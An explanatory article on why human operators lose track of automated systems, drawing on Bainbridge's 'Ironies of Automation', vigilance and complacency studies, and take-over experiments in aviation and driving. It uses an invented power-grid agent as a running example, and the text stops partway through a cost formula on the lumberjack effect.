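# Out-of-the-loop operators: why people lose track of automated systems, and how a machine can direct their attention in an emergency

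## What does it mean for an operator to be out of the loop?

An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow an automated process well enough to take over promptly and correctly. "Operator" here means anyone who supervises an automated system and has to step in when it reaches its limits, such as a controller in a power company's control room, a pilot flying on autopilot or a driver whose car steers itself. These operators have little to do most of the time, but when the automation fails they often have only minutes to do a lot of work. Researchers in human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, have studied the problem since the 1970s.

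### An example from the power grid

Grid operators work from control rooms, where they manage the flow of power over the lines, fit in planned maintenance and, above all, try to prevent blackouts. This description comes from *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, the company that runs the French high-voltage grid.

In an invented example with simplified numbers, one such operator supervises an automated agent, a program that reroutes power by itself. A region draws 1,800 megawatts through three identical lines, 600 on each. Each line has a thermal limit of 1,000 megawatts, the most it can carry for long without overheating. Engineers call the flow as a percentage of that limit the line loading, so each line has a loading of 60 percent. Above 100 percent, a line is in overload. It heats up and sags towards whatever is underneath,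 and after a while protective equipment disconnects it.

At 5:40 in the afternoon, lightning knocks out one of the three lines. The unexpected loss of a single piece of equipment is called a contingency, and a grid is "N-1 secure" if it can survive any one such loss. This grid was N-1 secure, so the two remaining lines now carry the same 1,800 megawatts at 90 percent of their limits, and nobody loses power. But the grid is no longer N-1 secure. If a second line failed, the last one would have to carry 180 percent of its limit and would soon drop out too. Engineers call this a cascading failure, in which each loss pushes power onto the remaining equipment and overloads it.

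Normally the agent would switch some connections at a substation to send part of the power along a fourth route. But it committed that route at two o'clock to relieve another line, and it has no other way to relieve these two. Demand is rising as people come home and cook dinner. It will pass 2,000 megawatts in about ten minutes, putting both lines over their limit, and peak at 2,100, or 105 percent of the limit on each. The agent sends an alert.

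The operator now has roughly ten minutes to find 100 megawatts. Marot and colleagues list the usual ways to do this: changing the connections, changing the output of power plants, drawing on batteries, or limiting consumption by a few percent. The agent has no useful connection changes left to make, and starting up a plant can take hours. Cutting consumption by just under 5 percent would be enough, though one more failure would still black out the region. An operator who had been running this grid by hand since lunch would probably manage, but the operator in the example has been watching an agent run it.

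### Supervisory control and the degree of automation

The arrangement in the example is supervisory control. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes a strict definition by Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, in which people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. In a control loop, sensors measure the process, a controller compares the measurement with a goal, and actuators change the process, which the sensors then measure again. A person is part of this loop under manual control but monitors it from outside under supervisory control.

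By the early 1980s this was already a common way to work. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found it in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail and the monitoring of hospital patients. They noted that such jobs require people to absorb a lot of information quickly and draw complicated inferences from it. A text by Sheridan on the website of HFES, the professional society for human factors researchers, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The grid operator only monitors on a quiet afternoon, but at 5:40 they also have to diagnose a problem and intervene within ten minutes.

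In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much of the work a machine does, from fully manual to fully automatic. But a machine can do nearly all of one kind of work and none of another, which a single scale doesn't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does across all four.

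In the control rooms that Marot and colleagues described in 2020, computers did much of the first two stages by collecting measurements, producing forecasts and running simulations. Operators still looked for remedies mostly by hand, then tried them in the simulator. The agent in the example does all four stages, so its degree of automation is much higher. Researchers disagree about whether a higher degree makes the eventual failure worse.

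### What the operator has lost track of

At 5:40, the operator lacks what is usually called situation awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the study of it mainly to aviation accidents. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, defined it in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Each level depends on the one below it.

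The alert helps at the level of perception. It can show that a line is out and that the other two are at 90 percent, but it may well not show that a switch changed position at two o'clock. That information is somewhere in the control room, but Marot and colleagues describe operators who supervise dozens of screens, and a switch that moved nearly four hours ago no longer draws anyone's attention.

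At the second level, the missing fact leads to mistakes. An operator who sees two lines at 90 percent, both under their limit, can easily conclude that the grid is safe. One who does realise that no margin is left will probably try the fourth route first, since that is the normal remedy, and will lose several of the ten minutes finding out why it does not work.

Projection is harder still, and an operator who has lost the second level has nothing to project from. Operators normally work with forecasts for the next few hours in five-minute steps, so they can see that demand will rise. But they have to combine the forecast with the lost line and the missing route to see that an overload is coming at ten to six. Marot and colleagues complain that existing tools work on snapshots and leave this anticipation to the operator.

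### Bainbridge's argument

The operator is in trouble partly because the agent did its job properly all afternoon. *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains the general problem and is still the usual starting point. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, but she opens by quoting a passage that gives electric power networks as an example of highly automated systems that still need people.

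Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit people's strengths, and often nobody thought much about how to support the person doing them. The tasks are to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced.

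Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few actions, and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of only monitoring, an expert may control the process like a beginner again. They may also struggle to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged adjustment. By the time they take over, something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than the average operator.

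Operators also forget knowledge of the process that they rarely use. Bainbridge argues that they build usable knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so they will mostly not retain classroom teaching without practice. The supervisors of her day relied on their experience of running plants by hand, which their successors would not have.

She also describes working storage, the operator's running picture of the process. It contains the predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out, not just readings, and it takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The grid operator has ten minutes to build that picture and fix the problem.

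The operator's remaining job is monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people could not effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She thinks it is a more serious problem that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer bases its decisions on more factors than a person can consider, and makes them faster, the person cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why it should rely on human judgement to accept or reject the result.

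Good control can also hide a failure. While the controller compensates for a growing fault, the readings stay normal, and the trend becomes visible only when it is too late to correct. Similarly, in the example, the agent kept the line loadings well within limits by using up the reserve, and the loadings did not show that the reserve was gone.

Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". Better automation does not remove this difficulty, because an operator who rarely intervenes gets little practice. She suggests that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take her word "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger, and they make the same criticism of training, procedures and design, the field's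 other standard remedies.

The argument matters most for processes that have to keep running and that go wrong over minutes. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight. A power grid is another case, since switching off the region would cause the blackout that the operator is trying to prevent. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically. If a process fails within seconds, no operator can help, and Bainbridge says that it needs a reliable automatic response or, where the consequences of failure are unacceptable, should not be built.

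Her paper analyzes tasks and cites other people's studies, but she ran no experiment of her own. In one study she cites, pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply when the environment was abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. So automation can free up attention as well as drain it. Marot and colleagues apply her warning to power grids. They argue that operators now know their own area deeply, and that a system with persuasive recommendations could erode that expertise, with potentially catastrophic results when the system fails. Their forecast is plausible, but they base it on analogy and don't measure the effect.

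### Which loop?

The phrase is older than Bainbridge's paper. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of its earliest uses in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which mentions that the controller could be "left out of the loop" while a computer directs the planes. The patent does not define the phrase. When Merat and colleagues met as a working group of specialists from universities, research institutes and carmakers, they did not agree on what the loop was.

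Part of the confusion comes from using "loop" for two things, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues point out in *Humanwashing* (2026). One is the control loop, the circuit of sensors, controller and actuators, and being in it means that you act. The other is an information loop. When a colleague keeps you in the loop, you hear what is going on but usually don't have to act on it. Wilson and colleagues read Endsley and Esin Kiris, whose 1995 experiment helped to formalise the out-of-the-loop problem, as writing mainly about the information loop.

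They object to the phrase "human in the loop" when it is used to reassure people about AI systems that make decisions in areas such as healthcare or finance. They see no real loop in these systems, because the decision does not routinely flow back to the places the information came from. They call this reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The objection is weaker for a power grid, which has real sensors and switches and hence a real control loop, but the distinction is still useful there.

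The grid operator left the control loop on the day the company installed the agent, as everyone intended. The operator also dropped out of the information loop sometime after two o'clock, which nobody intended or noticed. The alert at 5:40 puts them back in the control loop but does much less to put them back in the information loop.

Merat and colleagues build both aspects into their definitions, which they wrote for drivers:

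- **In the loop:** in physical control of the vehicle and monitoring the situation.
- **On the loop:** not in physical control, but monitoring.
- **Out of the loop:** not monitoring, whether or not in physical control.

For a grid, "physical control" would mean giving the switching commands. The last definition is broad enough to include a person who has the controls but does not follow the situation, such as a daydreaming driver or the grid operator just after the alert.

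Merat and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean understanding how the situation will develop, including what the automated system is doing, so someone can look straight at the right screen and still be out of the loop. They also treat the three states as regions on a continuum, which makes the definition more realistic but harder to use in an experiment. Researchers can easily record whether a driver's hands are on the wheel. To measure monitoring, most studies have tracked the driver's eyes, largely because that is easy, but where a person looks is only indirect evidence of what they understand.

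Being out of the loop is not always a fault. Some driving systems don't require the driver to supervise, only to respond to a take-over request, the signal that the car is handing back control. Such a driver is out of the loop by design, although Merat and colleagues suspect that in practice some drivers may have to keep monitoring to respond properly. Grid operators have no such exemption, since Marot and colleagues leave them responsible for the grid however much of the work an assistant does.

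## Why do attention, understanding and skill fade while the automation works?

It is hard to keep watching an automated agent, even for a grid operator who is responsible for everything it does. An operator who does keep watching can still lose the understanding and skill needed to take over. Attention, understanding and skill fade for different reasons, and researchers have mostly studied them in separate experiments.

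### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed targets. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours. Now and then it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent in the second, and did not recover after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015), thousands of laboratory experiments have found it since, and most of the decline usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

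Psychologists still disagree about why attention fades. One explanation is depletion, in which people find watching a dial stressful and use up mental resources faster than they can restore them. Another is underload, in which the task requires so little that attention drifts to something else. *Attention and automation*, a paper on mental workload, treats good performance as a balance between what the task demands and what the operator can supply, so too little work can be a problem as well as too much. Some psychologists add that the drift is partly a choice, because people learn how rarely the signal comes and decide that their attention is more useful elsewhere. The dispute matters in practice because the cause determines whether an operator needs rest or more to do.

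Casner and Schooler went beyond the laboratory task by studying 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a full-motion simulator. The pilots served as the "pilot monitoring", the crew member who watches while the other flies. Airlines created this role after a 1972 crash in which the whole crew worked on a faulty indicator light while the aircraft descended into the Everglades. Part of the job is to call out assigned altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends. The researchers counted missed callouts and, about every two minutes, asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight.

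The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, even with an experimenter sitting behind them. Only one pilot made every callout. They did no worse at the end of a flight segment than at the start, so there was no sign of a vigilance decrement. The segments were short, averaging 16.5 minutes, but a decrement can show in that time in the laboratory. Casner and Schooler think the pilots didn't show one because radio calls, checklists and talk with the other pilot interrupted their monitoring every few minutes. But the interruptions also led pilots to miss callouts. They made only 42 percent of the callouts that fell due while they were busy with something else, against 82 percent when they were just monitoring.

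Pilots who had no other task reported off-task thoughts 43 percent of the time, starting in the first minutes of a segment, before boredom had time to build up. Experienced pilots already know how often they will be needed on a routine flight.

Pilots also seemed to choose when to let their minds wander. During the approach to the airport, air traffic control leaves gaps between altitude assignments, and 84 percent of pilots' off-task thoughts occurred in those gaps, where they did no harm. During the arrival, the phase before the approach, altitude assignments follow one another without gaps, but pilots' minds still wandered. They made 68 percent of the callouts due just before a report of off-task thoughts, compared with 91 percent of those due just before an on-task report. This evidence is indirect, because a thought reported up to two minutes after a missed callout may not have caused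 the miss. Casner and Schooler could not explain 12 of the 35 misses.

Surprisingly, the monitoring pilots' minds wandered about as often whether the other pilot used the autopilot or flew by hand. Their role made a bigger difference. At the highest level of automation, both pilots had little to do but watch, yet the same people reported off-task thoughts on 21 percent of probes as pilot flying and 41 percent as pilot monitoring. Perhaps a grid operator's mind will wander more if they think of the agent as running the grid than if they still think of the grid as their own, though a simulator study of 16 pilots is weak evidence for that.

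Automation can also free people to think about more important things, as its designers hope. In *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, pilots thought more about the flight as a whole at higher levels of automation. But when the flight was going to plan and they didn't need to touch the automation, they were more likely to think about things unrelated to the flight.

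An operator can stop following a display because they are getting sleepy or because nothing has happened for a while. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the two causes by tracking eye movements. Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The values on the display wavered constantly, and occasionally one of them really changed. The volunteers had to judge whether each real change was correct. They waited between 8 and 92 seconds for each one, and the researchers chose the waits so that the volunteers could not tell from a long wait that the next change was due.

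After long waits, people responded more slowly. Their eyes had also moved less in the seconds before the change and rested longer on each point. Over the 90 minutes, people blinked more often and for longer, and their eyelids seemed to droop, although this varied a lot between people. But they did not become slower or less accurate over that time. So disengagement hurt performance within a minute or so, but the drop in alertness over the session did not.

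The second result needs some caution because the volunteers had a break halfway through, which may have revived them. Ficarella and colleagues also left out the roughly one trial in ten where the volunteer gave no answer, although a vigilance decrement usually consists of missed signals. Their best attempt to predict slow responses from eye movements, as a practical warning system might, was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

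### Complacency, and when it pays to check less

Even a wide-awake operator may check an automated system too rarely. Complacency, in the strict sense, means checking it less than its real failure rate warrants. The standard demonstration, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. Participants steered the simulated aircraft and balanced its fuel tanks by hand while the computer watched a set of gauges for faults. The computer missed some faults, which participants had to catch themselves.

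*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 adults in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and a fault the computer missed stayed on the gauge for up to ten seconds. The computer always caught 14 of the 16 for some people and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. All the participants knew the automation was imperfect.

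The groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, people with constant automation caught significantly fewer of the faults the computer missed, while people with alternating automation were soon catching more than 80 percent of them. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

Surprisingly, people whose computer missed 7 faults in every block were no more watchful than people whose computer missed 2, so high reliability alone can't explain the effect. The researchers borrow an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a view of a device when they first meet it and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. Operators would then have little reason to revise their view of an agent that has run a grid smoothly for a year.

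The effect also depended on people having other work. In the 1993 experiments, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is hard to explain by underload, which should make people perform worse when they have less to do. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, and failures came every few minutes, much more often than a grid operator would see them.

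Missing failures is not proof of complacency, because checking takes time that the operator could spend on something else. A simple calculation shows how much checking is worth it. Suppose that each check costs c, that unreported failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, and that each failure costs h for every hour it goes unnoticed. An operator who checks every T hours pays c/T per hour for checking. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so failures cost λhT/2 per hour. The total is smallest when

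T = √(2c / λh)

For example, suppose a check takes one minute, a failure creates 30 minutes of extra work for each hour it goes unnoticed, and failures happen once in 100 hours. The best interval between checks is then about two and a half hours. If failures happen once in 10,000 hours, the best interval is about 26 hours. Failures that are 100 times rarer justify checking a tenth as often, so it is sensible for an operator to check less often as the agent proves reliable.

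But the formula assumes that damage grows steadily with time, and on a power grid it can increase suddenly. Once protective equipment has disconnected an overloaded line, noticing the problem no longer prevents the harm. So however rare faults are, the operator has to check at intervals shorter than the time a fault takes to become irreversible, or accept occasional regional blackouts.

The formula also assumes that the operator knows the failure rate. By a common statistical rule of thumb, 300 days without a failure are still compatible with a true rate of one failure in 100 days, but most people would feel much safer by then than that rate warrants. The rate also changes with the situation. An agent that has just committed its last spare route is more likely to need help in the next hour than its yearly record suggests.

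*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a similar approach to a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That makes sense for a task like Parasuraman's, where a fault disappears after ten seconds and people have to look at least that often to be sure of catching it. People with constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than the optimum, but they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The experiments show that steady automation leads busy people to miss failures, but it is still unclear whether this should be called complacency.

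### Understanding less by deciding less

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), a review article, traces the problem to complacency and the vigilance decrement, which are both failures to look. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris suspected that when a machine makes the decisions, people also understand less of what they do look at.

To test this, researchers have to measure understanding separately from perception. They usually use a freeze probe, in which they stop a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask questions. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark asked yes-or-no questions about a simulated fuel system. "Is this pump on?" tests perception. "Is the level in this tank rising?" tests comprehension, because the person has to combine the states of several pumps.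 "Will this tank fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds?" tests projection.

In their 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored rules. They compared five levels of control:

- The person decided alone.
- The system gave advice.
- The system acted if the person agreed.
- The system acted unless the person vetoed it.
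- The system decided and acted with no say for the person.

Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

After the failure, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. They also had lower situation awareness, though the loss was smaller for people who had kept some control. The loss was in comprehension, while people under full automation still perceived the basic facts about as well as the others. If they had stopped looking, they would have missed the facts too, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was passive processing. People have to connect the facts to each other when they work out a decision themselves, but not when they watch a machine decide.

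This would explain why the grid operator can look at two lines at 90 percent and see nothing wrong. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people ran a fast-changing control task, shared with a computer in various ways, and had a lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer chose among the options. This looks like the reverse of the 1995 result. Time pressure may explain the difference. Handing over the decision frees attention for the situation when someone is already stretched, but in an unhurried task, making the decision may be most of what keeps them thinking about the situation.

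A supervisor would also struggle to tell from the outside that an operator has stopped understanding. Smith and colleagues used sensors to record the brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating of 31 people, then built models to predict their answers to the freeze probes from these signals. On data not used to build the models, the signals accounted for 26 percent of the variation in projection scores and 14 percent in perception scores, but essentially none in comprehension scores.

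### Lost feedback and mode confusion

People learn from doing a task by hand. A grid operator who had switched the fourth route at two o'clock would probably remember at 5:40 that it was in use, but one who had left the switching to the agent would have no such memory. In the 1999 experiment, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions for them, as long as it worked, but they recovered worse when it failed. This may be because they had stopped seeing how the process responded to each action.

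Operators also have to keep track of the automation's own state. Slides by SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's company, list awareness of this state alongside awareness of the system the automation controls. The state includes the automation's mode, the setting that determines what it is controlling and how it interprets instructions. Mode confusion happens when the operator believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another, so they give instructions suited to the wrong mode.

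The slides give a possible example from 1992, when an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, a mistake that even attentive, skilled pilots could make. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have come down about four times as steeply as they intended.

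Partial automation may cause the same trouble in a milder form. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots on a missed approach, where the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The pilots steered by hand but had a flight director, which shows them what control movements to make, and an autothrottle, which sets engine power. They strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 when they flew with neither aid. Casner and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern earlier in the flight, and suggest that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when the autopilot is off. Another possible explanation is that the missed approach happens too fast.

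A grid agent could easily have modes too. It might carry out its own switching plans on most days but only propose them during maintenance work. An operator who forgets that the agent is in maintenance mode would see a good plan on the screen and wait for the agent to carry it out.

### Losing the skill to take over

Casner and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well pilots still fly after years of using automation. Their pilots had spent 73 percent of their flight time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a pre-programmed route and works out each step on the way. In the simulator, the researchers took away the automatic systems and scored the pilots' performance.

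The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival, with no autopilot or flight director, they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments, although only 2 of the 16 said they practised flying this way even sometimes. Most had kept the smooth manual control that Bainbridge expected experts to lose.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer, which none of the 16 reported practising. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure. Four never set the final approach course, and flew at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where a crew must give up the landing if it can't see the runway. Three others announced that point at least three miles too early or too late. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the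 approach. Only one of the 16 made none of these errors.

The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Pilots almost always said something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All five pilots who did not check the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit drifted. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

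This is bad news for power grids, because grid operators mainly have to keep track of a plan, know which steps are done and work out why readings disagree, and these are the abilities that declined most in the cockpit. Grid control involves almost no hand-eye skill.

Casner and colleagues did not measure the same pilots earlier in their careers, though, or compare them with pilots who fly without automation. They also chose an airport that most of the pilots had never flown to and a copilot who volunteered no help, so some of the errors may come from the difficulty of the test rather than lost skill. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer gives better evidence of forgetting. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their other cognitive skills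 had clearly deteriorated.

Airline pilots watch the computer navigate, which could in principle keep them in practice if they followed each step. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who reported more off-task thoughts also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30 percent of the differences between pilots. They take this as a sign that pilots gradually lose the skill if they let their minds wander while the computer navigates. That may be right, but some pilots may concentrate less well than others, and so both daydream more and navigate worse on the day.

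### Minutes and months

These mechanisms set in at very different speeds. Ficarella's volunteers slowed down after waits of about a minute. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 experiments, and Mackworth's observers performed worse by their second half hour. Passive processing and lost feedback take effect immediately, since the operator misses the reasoning behind a switching action as soon as the agent takes it.

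Skill takes longer than an afternoon to fade. In another experiment from the 1992 report, people who alternated between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks were no worse at manual control when they returned to it. Mengelkoch's pilots lost their grasp of procedures over four months.

A break or a change of task may therefore help an operator whose attention has drifted, but one who hasn't diagnosed a fault by hand for a year needs practice instead. Operators also need to know what the agent has done, and that information has to come from the agent or its display.

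## How well do people take over, and does more automation make it worse?

When the alert comes at 5:40, the grid operator has to switch from watching to acting. Researchers call this transfer of control from machine to person a take-over. They have studied it extensively in driving simulators, where a volunteer can let the car drive for a few minutes and then be given back control seconds before a collision. Other researchers compare machines with different levels of automation to see whether people cope worse when a highly automated one fails. They disagree, especially about experienced operators in real control rooms.

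### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

Many driving experiments simulate Level 3 automation, in which the driver need not supervise the car but must respond to a take-over request. Researchers can time how long the driver takes to touch the wheel or a pedal. They can also try to find out how soon the driver understands the traffic, and judge how good the manoeuvre is.

People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on the difficulty of a side task. The task did not change how quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel, but it made the take-over significantly worse. In another experiment the paper describes, drivers who had practised take-overs regained control faster than drivers who had only read about them or followed a tutorial, but practice did not improve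 where they looked. Reaching for the wheel seems to be the easy part, so a test that times only that will overstate how ready people are. The equivalent test in a control room would time only how quickly operators acknowledge an alert.

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of take-over time. According to Schnebelen and colleagues' summary, drivers took longer when the situation was less urgent, when they were using a handheld device or doing a visual task, or when they had never taken over before. A second meta-analysis, which also covered collisions and how steadily people drove, found that people took over better when they had plenty of time, no traffic around them and some training.

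So urgency seems to make drivers respond faster but not better, which is a reason not to treat an average take-over time as the time people need. Drivers who have only a few seconds will act in that time, but they may do the wrong thing. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* that a driver can take over quickly by braking hard, which shifts the danger to the car behind.

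Watching the road does not guarantee a good take-over either. Victor and colleagues reported in 2018 that some drivers who had their eyes on the road still hit the obstacle. A gaze-tracking camera would have rated them as attentive. Perhaps they saw the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it, and so did not realize they had to act.

### Why some drivers crash and others don't

Schnebelen and colleagues studied whether a driver's abilities predict a successful take-over. They analysed data from 113 drivers aged 20 to 60, who practised with the automation and then faced a single emergency.

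The simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 kilometres per hour in the right-hand lane while the driver read a scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front moved left and revealed a stationary one eight seconds ahead. The car asked the driver to take over. Two faster cars were approaching in the left-hand lane. Both were visible in the mirror at first, but within three seconds of the request the nearer one had entered the blind spot. Drivers had about five seconds, counting the two before the request, to notice the nearer car and judge its speed.

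Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision. Of these, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot and changed lanes behind both cars, and 22 moved in between them. The other 50 drivers hit something, usually the first of the two fast cars. They apparently responded to the obstacle ahead without taking in the traffic beside them.

After the drive, participants marked on a diagram which other vehicles they had seen and how fast each was going, for a score of up to three. Drivers who avoided a collision scored somewhat higher, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The test may understate the difference, because drivers who hit a car would know it was there even if they hadn't noticed it before the collision.

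Differences in ability were also modest. The researchers compared 15 measures, including age, driving experience and tests of memory, attention and planning. Only two differed between the groups, and neither difference would be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Drivers who avoided a collision had better spatial memory, while those who crashed were better at stopping an action already under way. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that people with strong self-control shut out the road while they were reading and then struggled to switch back. But they did not track anyone's eyes, so this is a guess.

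The researchers also built a statistical model that used five of the measures to predict who would crash. It was right about 80 of the 113 drivers, or 71 percent, compared with 56 percent for predicting that no one would crash. It missed 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed. The 71 percent is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the five measures by trying every combination on the same 113 people. The model did beat chance when they tested it against shuffled data, but the test didn't account for this selection because it used only the five measures they had already chosen.

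A company could not use such a model to pick people who will take over well. The experiment does show that many ordinary drivers can fail a hard take-over after only six minutes of reading, even when warned that the car might hand back control. It does not show how often drivers would crash on a real road, because the researchers borrowed a scenario that had split an earlier group of drivers almost evenly.

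### Measuring readiness

A driver's state at the time may predict takeover performance better than stable abilities, which predict little of it. Liang and colleagues tested two aspects of that state, situation awareness and spare capacity. They define spare capacity as the driver's capability minus the demands of the situation, so it shrinks when traffic is heavy or the driver is busy with something else.

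In a simulator study, 57 drivers each took over nine times, across three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task. Each take-over request came seven seconds before the car would have crashed. The researchers measured awareness and spare mental capacity with questionnaires and eye tracking, and collected 466 usable take-overs. Drivers with better awareness responded faster, especially in their first reflexive movements. Spare capacity mattered more for the quality of the take-over, as measured by the drivers' own ratings and the car's path.

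This suggests that information about the situation could speed up an operator's first response, while relief from other work could improve what follows. But the drivers filled in the questionnaires after each take-over, so those who had just done well may have decided in hindsight that they had been alert and had capacity to spare. The request also came only 30 to 60 seconds into each session, so the drivers knew they would soon have to take over and had little time to fall out of the loop.

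The kind of emergency can matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator respond either to a pedestrian or to a crash on the road ahead. Before the emergency, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. Drivers responded to pedestrians with longer, more variable manoeuvres and to crashes with faster, steadier ones. The tasks had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. Drivers' heart rate, sweating and brain activity varied less consistently from one task to another.

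Some models that use such signals do better than the ability tests. Schnebelen and colleagues mention one that used pupil measurements to predict with 82 percent accuracy whether a take-over would be safe, and another that reached 84 percent by combining eye and body signals. These figures are hard to compare because researchers use different emergencies and different definitions of a good take-over. If Azimi and colleagues are right, a monitor that measures only the person will also miss much of what makes a take-over hard. A grid agent at least has a record of which line is out and which remedies it has already used.

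### The lumberjack claim

The driving experiments don't show whether a person would do better with a machine that did less. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues addressed this question in an influential meta-analysis. They tested what human factors researchers call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. As the degree of automation rises, people should perform better and have a lower workload while the automation works, but lose situation awareness and perform worse when it fails.

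*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the meta-analysis again. Three of the meta-analysis's four authors worked on this paper too. The meta-analysis covered 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation on the same task. Each study had to measure routine performance on that task, and also either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before it. Some also measured workload. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse.

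According to slides from an event at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, people lose awareness because of complacency and poorer understanding, both described earlier, and because they follow the automation's advice without checking the data behind it. The lumberjack claim is partly a prediction about what happens when these problems add up and the automation then fails.

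The claim does not imply that a company should automate less. Suppose that the automation fails on a fraction p of shifts. Compared with a simpler system, a more automated one saves r on every shift without a failure, but adds f to the harm on every shift with one. If both systems fail equally often, more automation pays on average when

(1 − p) r > p f

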